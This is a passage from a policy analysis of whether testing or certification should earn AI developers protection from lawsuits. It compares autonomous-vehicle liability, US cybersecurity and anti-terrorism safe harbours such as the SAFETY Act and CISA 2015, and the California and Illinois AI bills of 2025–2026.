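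The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit is about $128 million and the award would fall by $72 million. If it means the victims' full losses, the limit is about $387 million and the award would stay the same. The Foundation also argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation in this case.

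Tesla's supporters have also sought help from legislators. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 relaying a report by the news site Electrek, describes a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it. Manufacturers would have less need for such a bill if meeting existing standards already protected them.

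Most AI developers are closer to Tesla than to Honda in *Geier*, because they sell a system that a person is supposed to supervise, and no federal standard specifies how it must work. They can still be liable when the user is careless. The jury found McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but Tesla still had to pay for a third of the losses. A developer that had followed recognised standards and taken a government test could use that record to oppose punitive damages, as Tesla's supporters are trying to do, but the record would be less useful against a claim for compensation.

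### Crash reports and the bills in Congress

Since June 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, so it does not depend on lawsuits to learn about them. The order covers serious crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company that leaves out important facts can face penalties, unlike an AI developer that ignores the voluntary guidance on control incidents.

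In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report.

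The reports help regulators spot dangerous patterns, but they do not show how safe a system is overall. NHTSA's order counts crashes without requiring companies to report how many miles they drove. Ten crashes would be alarming over a million miles but might be excellent over a hundred million. In a letter to NHTSA published in June 2026, Senator Markey cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of using misleading statistics to promote its Full Self-Driving software (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He said gaps in the agency's data collection made this possible. AI incident reports would have the same weakness unless developers also disclosed how much people used their models.

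Congress has debated a national law on automated vehicles for almost a decade. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have let companies sell up to 100,000 exempt vehicles a year and stopped states from regulating how automated vehicles are designed or perform. Injured people could still have sued, because the bill kept the saving clause and stated that its new limits on state law did not preempt common-law claims. A similar bill failed in the Senate, partly because trial lawyers and some senators wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration.

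House Republicans revived the idea in 2026. Their SELF DRIVE Act would raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 and require companies to prepare a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Congress had not raised the limit by September, when Axios reported that Zoox was still subject to it. Lawsuits remain part of the argument. In a July opinion column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) blamed the lawyers who represent crash victims for delaying safer cars. Both groups have a financial interest, since those lawyers profit from claims and manufacturers would profit from fewer claims.

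A safety case would be a better basis for legal protection than a simple certificate, because the company would have to explain why it thought the vehicle was safe. But the company's argument can be wrong, so Congress would have little reason to let a safety case block lawsuits unless an independent reviewer had checked it.

Other proposals are narrower. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026). The Trump administration is working on rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Under *Williamson*, such rules would not block most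 lawsuits if NHTSA wrote them as minimum requirements. NHTSA could give companies more protection from lawsuits by explaining that road safety depended on letting them try different approaches.

### Britain moves responsibility to the company

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car does not count as self-driving until the government authorises it. To qualify, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally, without anyone watching the road. The government must set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Authorisation is a judgement about the finished vehicle, which neither an American manufacturer's label nor a CAISI test provides.

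Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or the software developer, which takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. If the vehicle starts breaking traffic laws, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. A company that hides safety information from regulators commits a crime.

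The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person generally cannot be guilty of speeding, running a red light or other offences that arise from how it drives. The protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. They remain responsible for insuring the car, making sure children wear seat belts and similar duties. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the vehicle.

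Compensation works differently from criminal responsibility. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act adapts to the new system, the car's insurer pays people injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself. Injured people do not have to prove that the driver was careless or the software defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer. The insurer may refuse to cover an owner who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

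Suppose an authorised car misreads a junction and causes £2 million of injuries. The insurer pays the victims, then may recover the £2 million from the developer if it can prove that a software defect caused the crash. Otherwise it bears the loss. The victims avoid the kind of technical dispute that would make it hard for the hospital patient to prove causation. Insurers are better placed to pursue that dispute because they handle many similar claims.

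This system is not fully in operation. The government plans to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how often insurers will recover money from developers. Companies may also prefer to avoid authorisation by selling a capable system as driver assistance and telling the human to stay alert, which would leave the human responsible for the driving. The Act limits this tactic by making it a crime to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

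American states have taken smaller steps in the same direction. Texas, for example, treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when deciding who broke a traffic law. The rule does not determine who must compensate an injured person.

### What this means for AI developers

If Congress set minimum safety standards for frontier models and let developers certify themselves, courts would probably treat developers much like carmakers, and meeting the standards would rarely prevent a lawsuit. To get the kind of protection Honda had in *Geier*, developers would need a binding federal rule and good evidence that regulators wanted to preserve a choice between safeguards.

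A developer that asked the government to authorise its model to work without human supervision could end up with more liability. If the authorisation meant that hospital staff need not check the model's work, it would be hard to blame them for not checking it. A legislature that copied the British system would protect the hospital from penalties for the model's mistakes, make an insurer pay injured patients, and let the insurer seek to recover the money from the developer. Contracts might shift some of the cost back to the hospital, but they could not take away a patient's claim against the insurer.

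The British approach would work better for an AI agent that gave a patient the wrong dose than for the cyberattack in the invented case. A car's insurer can usually identify the vehicle and find out whether it was driving itself. After a cyberattack, the model the criminal used may remain unknown, and a single flaw could cause losses at hundreds of hospitals at once. Insurers would probably want to cap their payouts, leaving the victims or the government to bear the remaining losses.

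## What have cybersecurity and anti-terrorism safe harbours done in practice?

American lawmakers have offered companies legal protection in exchange for security measures in three main ways. Several states give companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised security framework. The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits against companies whose anti-terrorism products the government has reviewed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share data about cyber threats. Many companies have sought protection under the SAFETY Act, but courts have rarely had to apply any of these laws, and there is little evidence that the laws have made anyone safer.

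### State data-breach laws

Ohio created the first of the state defences in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company can defeat a tort claim over a data breach by proving that it maintained a written security programme, complied with it, and reasonably followed a framework on the state's list. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO 27000 family of standards. A hospital can rely on the federal security rules for health data instead. The security programme must also suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of protecting it.

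The defence is narrow. The law firm Locke Lord (2021) points out that it covers only tort claims alleging that poor security led to the breach. Customers can still sue for breach of contract, and a company sued in another state under that state's law cannot use the defence. It might not help the hospital in the invented case either. Ohio defines a data breach as someone acquiring data in a way that creates a material risk of fraud, so the defence would not apply if the criminal shut down the hospital's computers without taking anything.

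Other states have since passed their own versions, which differ a great deal.

| State | What the company gains | What it must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A defence to tort claims | Complied with a written programme that reasonably follows a listed framework |
| Utah (2021) | A defence to claims over poor security or a poor response to the breach | Reasonably complied with a listed framework or its own reasonable security programme |
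| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages | Complied with a programme based on a listed framework, and avoided gross negligence |
| Iowa (2023) | A defence to tort claims | Followed a listed framework and spent enough on security |
| Tennessee (2024) | No liability in class actions | Avoided gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Texas (2025) | No punitive damages, if it has fewer than 250 employees | Maintained a programme suited to its size |

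Connecticut's law shields companies from punitive damages (Gavejian and Lazzarotti, 2021), but Ohio's defence defeats the whole tort claim. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) describes laws in six states, including every state in the table except Texas, as shields against punitive damages, which understates Ohio's protection. Texas's AI statute, like its cybersecurity law, rewards companies for following a framework.

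Utah's law is easier on companies than Ohio's in some respects. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a company need only "reasonably" comply with its programme and may design the programme itself. But a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to act on it within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. An AI statute could usefully copy that exception, so that the developer in the hospital case would lose its protection if it had ignored the testers' report.

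Iowa's cybersecurity safe harbour requires a company to spend at least as much on its security programme as the largest expected loss that could reasonably result from a breach, meaning the possible damage multiplied by its probability. A company with a 3% chance of losing $10 million would have to spend at least $300,000. Judge Hand's formula for negligence uses a similar calculation, but to judge whether a particular precaution was worth its cost. Iowa's test counts total spending, so a company could meet it by buying expensive software that does little good.

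### Do the state laws improve security?

A company that wants to use Ohio's defence may find it hard to prove that it followed a framework. According to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, NIST's frameworks have no standard certification. The company would probably need expert witnesses and internal records.

Courts have said little about how closely a company must follow a framework. Ohio's law took effect in 2018, but the legal database Counsel Stack, in its entry for the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2026), lists only two related decisions, *Giddings v. CBIZ* and *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Commission*, both from 2025.

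Companies often do not need the defence. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), people who sue for damages in federal court must show concrete harm, and a mere risk of future harm is not enough. Many victims of data theft never suffer fraud that they can trace to the theft. Companies also tend to settle the claims that survive before anyone examines their security programmes in detail.

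A safe harbour is a weak incentive for a company that has little reason to fear a lawsuit. The Biden administration recognised this in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which, as NTIA notes, recommended safe harbours for software makers alongside new rules that would make them liable. The states mostly created safe harbours without adding liability.

No study appears to have measured whether the state safe harbours reduce breaches. The nearest evidence concerns laws that require companies to tell people when hackers have stolen their data, which every state adopted between 2003 and 2018. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* compared changes in states that had adopted these laws with changes in states that had not yet done so, and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. This is a reason to doubt that a modest legal incentive will change how companies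 protect data. It does not show that safe harbours fail, because they offer companies a reward, whereas notification laws expose them to embarrassment and expense.

Some of the enthusiasm comes from organisations with an interest in these laws. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, which publishes one of the frameworks on Ohio's list, calls the state's approach "a promising model" in Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*. The software company tenfold, which sells tools that help companies comply with NIST's standards, argues in *US Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws by State* that frightening companies with penalties can discourage them from acting.

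The main objection is that a company can complete a checklist and remain insecure. In 2024, Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a Florida bill that would have protected companies that substantially complied with a recognised standard, partly because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum. Supporters can reply that many small companies already do less than the minimum, and that Ohio also requires a company to design its security programme against anticipated threats and follow that programme. This argument is persuasive for a local clinic adopting basic controls for the first time, but less so for frontier developers, which already employ specialists in security and model safety and would learn little from a basic checklist.

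Frameworks also go out of date. Ohio gives a company one year to adapt after the publisher of its chosen framework revises it. NIST published version 2.0 of its cybersecurity framework in February 2024, almost six years after the previous version, so a company could rely on the 2018 text until February 2025. A year is a reasonable time to rewrite security policies, but an AI developer might release several models in that time, each with abilities that the old framework did not cover.

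### How the SAFETY Act works

Congress passed the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act, in the same law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawmakers worried that companies would hold back security products for fear of ruinous lawsuits if an attack succeeded. The Act lets a company submit its product to DHS for review in return for protection from those lawsuits. Because this review is voluntary, unlike the FDA's review of medical devices, the Act is the closest existing parallel to a safe harbour for AI testing.

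DHS offers two main levels of protection. It grants the lower one, designation, using criteria in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023). These include whether the product is effective, how large the potential claims are, and whether the company would probably not deploy it without protection. Frontier developers would struggle to meet the last criterion because they already release their models without a safe harbour.

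A designated seller must carry as much liability insurance as DHS requires, and that amount is also the most it can owe for one attack. DHS cannot require more insurance than the seller can buy on the world market without unreasonably distorting the product's price. If DHS requires $100 million of insurance and an attack causes $400 million of losses for which the seller would otherwise be liable, the victims together can recover only $100 million from the seller. They cannot get punitive damages, and any compensation they receive from other sources reduces what the seller owes them.

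The higher level is certification. DHS reviews the product's design, using safety and hazard analyses that the seller supplies, and decides whether the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. If DHS certifies the product, the seller can use the government contractor defence, which defeats a claim completely.

That defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* describes the SAFETY Act as writing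 this defence into statute.

Congress made the statutory version considerably more generous. It covers products sold to private customers, and courts must presume that it applies. According to DHS guidance described in Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015), the certificate establishes the presumption by itself. A victim can overcome it only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving DHS information. A victim would therefore lose if the seller designed the product carelessly but described it honestly and DHS missed the flaw.

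The Act also protects the seller's customers. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, victims may bring claims about an approved product only against its seller. But PSPA's *Safety Act Designation* summarises DHS's interpretation as leaving customers responsible for their own negligence. A stadium would not be liable if its approved metal detector failed, but it might be if its staff had switched the detector off.

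This protection applies only if the homeland security secretary decides that the event was an "act of terrorism". The act must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States, and involve a weapon or other method intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss, but the statute does not require a political motive.

### Many approvals, one famous dispute

The programme started slowly. By the end of February 2004, companies had submitted 18 full applications and DHS had approved none. An article from the Federal Bar Association (2008) called DHS's record "uneven at best" and criticised the burden of applying. Approvals later became much more common, and HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reports that DHS had granted more than 1,000 after about 15 years.

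DHS interprets "technology" broadly. Its approvals between July and September 2026 included an anthrax detector for mailrooms, high-security fencing, active-shooter drills, and the entire security programme of the Chicago White Sox's stadium, according to DHS's *Approved Technologies*. DHS's *Benefits To Your Company* says that designations typically last five years and that companies can renew them. That term may suit products such as fencing, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before its designation expired.

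DHS has also approved products that use AI. In June 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reported that DHS had designated a system that uses AI to screen bags for weapons. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission had accused its maker, Evolv, of exaggerating how well Evolv Express, its walk-through scanner, could tell weapons from harmless objects. The SAFETY Act limits claims for damages after an attack, so it does not stop regulators from bringing such a case over advertising.

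The only well-known attempt to use the Act in court followed the Las Vegas shooting of 1 October 2017. Stephen Paddock fired from the Mandalay Bay hotel into a crowd of 22,000 at a music festival, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival grounds. Victims sued, alleging among other things that the hotel had failed to notice Paddock bringing 21 suitcases of weapons to his rooms over about six days. They then withdrew their lawsuits, planning to refile.

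In July 2018, MGM sued hundreds of victims of the Route 91 Harvest Festival shooting before they sued it. It sought no money, but asked federal courts in seven states to declare that it was not liable. *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting* (Smart, 2019) explains that MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation, a security company with SAFETY Act certification, to protect the festival. MGM argued that the victims' claims concerned festival security because they had been hurt there, and that the Act allowed such claims only against the security company, not against a customer like MGM.

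The argument had serious weaknesses. Many victims blamed MGM for what happened inside the hotel, which had little to do with the company guarding the festival. The government also had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. In ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, Brian Finch, a lawyer who had followed the Act closely, said MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle". Smart argues that Congress never intended the Act to protect a hotel owner in this way, and that MGM was using it to control where and when victims could sue.

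No court decided the question. MGM agreed in October 2019 to pay up to $800 million, and a Nevada judge approved the settlement a year later. JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) reports that insurers paid $751 million of it and that MGM did not admit liability. MGM then dropped its own lawsuits, which, according to an analysis on JD Supra, were the only cases known at that time in which a company had used SAFETY Act certification as a defence.

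The Act may have strengthened MGM's negotiating position, but a company that was sure of its immunity would be unlikely to have settled for $800 million. The case also shows how a safe harbour for one company can create uncertainty about whether others are covered. If Congress gave AI developers a similar defence, deployers would probably argue that it covered them too. Lawmakers could avoid years of litigation by stating in the statute whether deployers are covered.

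Rare use in court does not prove that the Act has failed, because few terrorist attacks in the United States have involved an approved product, and Congress mainly wanted companies to sell more such products. The number of approvals suggests that companies value the protection, but it does not show how many products they would otherwise have held back. A baseball team, for example, would probably have guarded its stadium without the Act.

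### Could an AI developer use the SAFETY Act now?

The Act covers software, and Haynes Boone says a growing number of companies are seeking approval for cybersecurity products. However, the Act covers only products designed, modified or bought specifically to counter terrorism or limit its harm. A model built specifically to detect terrorist cyberattacks might therefore qualify, but a general-purpose frontier model probably would not.

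Even if the secretary declared the attack in the hospital case an act of terrorism, the Act's protection applies only to products deployed to defend against the attack or respond to it. It would therefore not protect the developer of the model that wrote the attack code, though it could protect the maker of security software that failed to stop the criminal.

A developer could instead seek approval for a separate safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. If DHS approved the filter and it later failed, the developer might argue that the victims' claims were about the filter. The victims would answer that the model had caused the harm. As in the MGM dispute, the result could depend on which product the court thought the claims concerned.

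### Protection for sharing threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies for sharing information, rather than for having good security. For example, if a bank discovers that hackers are using a website to spread malicious software and gives the address to other banks and the government, the Act protects it from lawsuits over sharing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that share also do not breach antitrust law, which might otherwise discourage competitors from cooperating, and the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Companies must remove personal information before sharing.

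Customers could still sue the bank if its weak security let the hackers in. The Act therefore removes a reason to keep quiet about an incident without excusing the carelessness that may have caused it. Lawmakers can defend this protection more easily than the SAFETY Act's, because victims give up very little.

Congress has let the law lapse twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reports that Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, which the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as retroactive to the original expiry date. A later stopgap funding bill extended the law to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key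 cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The law's basic bargain has broad support. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that members of both parties want a long extension, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked one. He wants Congress to prohibit officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that by November only the House version of the annual defence bill included a ten-year renewal. Thirty-five business groups urged Congress to adopt the House's version. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information without legal uncertainty.

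The lapses are a rough test of whether the protection matters, and accounts of their effect differ. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from joining in. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, a similar group for health organisations, saw a greater effect. He says in Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* that companies became less willing to share with the federal government during the 2025 lapse.

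These accounts are compatible, because companies that already trust one another may keep sharing without a statute, while a company dealing with the government has more to fear from disclosure or an investigation. Neither account is a measurement, and staff cuts at federal cybersecurity agencies probably also reduced the number of alerts they sent. Still, Weiss's experience suggests that legal protection matters most when companies share information with the government, as they would in AI testing.

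The 2015 Act does not mention AI, but it covers methods of defeating a security control, which might include a new technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A general finding that a model is good at writing attack code fits less well, because it describes an ability rather than a particular threat. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

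The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. In exchange, claimants cannot obtain the reports or use them as evidence in court, though they can still obtain the company's ordinary records of the incident. A similar law for AI would protect developers more firmly than the White House's advice to agencies in late 2026, because it would bind state courts.

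### Which model fits frontier AI testing?

Current AI tests most closely resemble the sharing of threat data. A developer voluntarily gives the government sensitive material, and officials learn from it without deciding whether the product is safe. The best protection would therefore cover the exchange itself, such as by keeping the testers' report out of evidence, as Congress already does with transport accident reports.

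The state data-breach laws fit CAISI's testing less well. They require no government examination in advance, and a court decides after a breach whether the company followed a written framework. CAISI examines the model but has no agreed standard for it to meet. If NIST wrote a detailed standard for frontier safeguards, a defence like Ohio's would become more practical, and an exception like Utah's for known threats would stop a developer from using that defence after ignoring a bad test result.

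In both SAFETY Act certification and CAISI's AI testing, a company volunteers its product for expert review. But to certify a product, DHS must find that it is safe for its intended use, and CAISI makes no such finding. AI testing more closely resembles a lesser form of designation that DHS grants to promising products still undergoing testing. This designation typically lasts three years and caps the seller's liability, but does not give the seller the government contractor defence.

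The Illinois bill that would have granted immunity combined features of these models in a way that favoured developers. It would have recognised an agreement that gave a federal agency access to frontier models, helped the agency evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, and let it publish information about released models. Those terms cover an exchange of information and do not require the agency to find anything safe, yet the bill offered protection closer to what DHS gives a certified product.

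If lawmakers want to limit damages, the SAFETY Act's insurance requirement is the feature most worth copying. It ensures that victims can recover something even if the company goes bankrupt, and it gives insurers a reason to check the company's precautions. With a cap of $100 million, if a flaw cost a single hospital patient $10 million, the patient could recover all of it. But if the same flaw led to $2 billion of losses at hospitals across the country, the victims would receive an average of five cents per dollar lost.

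## Which AI laws and bills trade testing or certification for legal protection?

No American legislature appears to have given AI developers firm protection from injury lawsuits in return for testing. California and Connecticut have passed measures that let a developer show a court that an outside body checked its model. Texas offers a stronger defence, but only in cases brought by the state's attorney general. An Illinois bill would have granted immunity to developers that signed a federal testing agreement, but it stalled in May 2026.

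| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the company does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Dead | Has a private body certify its model | Affirmative defence |
| California SB 813, May 2025 version | Dead | The same | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| California SB 813, final version | Enacted | Has an audit done to a recognised standard | The audit is relevant evidence |
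| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled | Publishes safety documents, or signs an access agreement | Immunity for the largest disasters |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature | Hires an auditor every year, as a legal duty | Nothing in court |
| Connecticut pilot | Passed by the legislature; starts in October 2027 | Has an approved body verify its model | Evidence in private injury suits only |
| Virginia study | Enacted | Nothing | Nothing |
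| Texas AI statute | In force | Finds its own violation through testing or review | Defence against the attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Undergoes checks twice a year, as a legal duty | Possibly a freeze on state AI laws |
| SANDBOX Act | Pending | Applies with a plan for managing risks | Temporary waiver of federal rules |

### California's retreat from a defence to a piece of evidence

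Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a plan for private certification, similar to one that the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed. The state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications whose makers took "heightened care". If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence to all claims except those for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

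The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, described the bill's defence as near total immunity that would protect deployers and users as well as developers. In the committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Deployers would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they found might later help to prove intent.

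The committee also distrusted the certifiers because they would compete for developers' business, and a lenient certifier would attract more of it. Each would audit its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not change its plan for assessing models. A certifier that did its job badly risked losing only its state approval. The committee thought that gaining customers' trust might be enough incentive for developers to get certified.

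The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, pointed out that a company can already tell a jury that it followed a good standard. The group saw no reason an injured person should lose her case because the company had followed a poor one. A coalition of child-welfare and technology groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that shoots down an airliner by mistake. In that case, the developer would keep its defence even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

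Industry groups also opposed the bill, although it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms such as "significant harm" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to approve certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established international standards and objected that companies would have too little say. These groups evidently did not think the defence justified a new certification system run by outsiders.

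Besides Fathom, the bill's supporters included a group of academics and civil society experts, who argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could update safety standards faster. That is a good reason to use independent certifiers, but not to let a certificate defeat a negligence claim.

McNerney agreed to weaken the defence in April 2025. Under the amended bill, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care, until the claimant introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The amendments removed all protection for deployers. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none.

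The new presumption was weak. In the hospital case, the government report on the model's attack code would probably be enough to overcome it.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee next considered the bill's effect on the state budget. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the committee estimated that a day in court costs about $10,500 and warned that the presumption could make cases more complex. It also thought the presumption might encourage people to sue who otherwise would not, which is hard to understand, since the presumption favoured defendants. According to Plural Policy (2025), a legislative database, the committee held the bill on 23 May, which stopped it for the year.

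McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. The bill now created a state commission to approve the certifiers, renamed "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for dropping the presumption, though the trial lawyers still opposed the bill and the budget committee had worried about its cost to the courts. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered a complete defence, now complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives".

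In the June version of the bill, a seven-member commission would have set minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to go further. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments on 24 August also removed the commission and the state-written standards.

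### What the final California law does

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court must treat the existence of an audit that followed a state-identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

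This changes little, because California courts already admit most relevant evidence of a company's precautions. The clause makes it harder for a claimant to keep an audit from the jury, and it stops a developer from arguing that the audit is conclusive. It also covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found, so a developer could present an unfavourable audit as evidence of diligence. The patient could respond by citing the findings.

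A CAISI test would probably not count under the clause, because CAISI measures what a model can do, while the California law is mainly about auditing a company's internal controls against a standard the state has identified. The developer could still offer the federal test results as evidence under the ordinary rules.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to the clause in a letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). It argued that the bill never explained who identifies a standard or how. It also feared that companies would buy audits defensively, since a jury that heard about one developer's audit might wonder why another had none. The group asked legislators to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence.

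They did not add it. The law provides only that failing to comply with an identified standard does not by itself create liability. The patient could still cite the missing audit alongside other evidence, especially if most of the developer's competitors had one. The trade group is probably right that this will put pressure on companies. For anyone who wants more auditing, that pressure may be the most useful part of the law, and it does not leave injured people worse off.

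The law also partly addresses the concern that certifiers will be lenient. A company may pay its IVO a market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. A company that dislikes the result can still hire a different IVO the following year.

### Illinois's offer of immunity

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and met certain conditions. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

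A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something without meaningful human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it.

The hospital patient could therefore still have sued, because she was one victim and a human criminal directed the attack. If an AI agent had instead shut down a hospital network on its own, seriously injuring 99 patients and doing less than $1 billion of damage, all of them could have sued for negligence, but if it had injured 100, none could have, provided the developer had met the conditions. The bill thus removed the threat of lawsuits over the most harmful accidents. A cap on damages with compulsory insurance, as in the SAFETY Act, would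 at least have left the victims something, even if, as the bill's supporters could argue, damages on that scale would bankrupt most companies before every victim was paid.

A developer would ordinarily qualify by publishing a safety protocol, summarising how it tests for serious risks and what it does about them, and a report on each new model, summarising the test results. It could redact trade secrets from both. The developer had to follow its protocol before releasing a model, but the bill did not make immunity depend on following it afterwards. It could skip both documents if it did not reasonably expect the new model to differ materially, in abilities or risks, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

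The bill also offered two shortcuts to any developer that had already produced a similar protocol. The developer could agree to be bound by the safety requirements that the European Union adopts under Article 56 of its AI Act, or it could sign an agreement with a federal agency. That agreement had to allow evaluation of the developer's frontier models and let the government release information about models already on the market.

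The model did not have to pass a test for the developer to keep its immunity. An agreement that enabled access was enough, even if the agency never examined the model that later caused the disaster. Read literally, the shortcut would also have excused a developer that broke its own protocol, because the law would have treated any developer with such an agreement as having complied.

It is unclear whether CAISI's existing agreements would have qualified. The bill required terms that at least allowed publication, and NIST's announcements do not commit the government to publishing anything.

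A developer could have lost its immunity because of what testing found. If officials found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon and the developer released it unchanged, victims would have had a strong argument that the developer acted recklessly. A developer that signed an agreement but was never tested would have faced less of this risk. The bill therefore gave developers a reason to sign agreements but little reason to want thorough tests.

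The immunity would also often not have applied outside Illinois. An Illinois statute does not change the tort law of California or New York, and a disaster large enough to count as a critical harm would probably have victims in several states.
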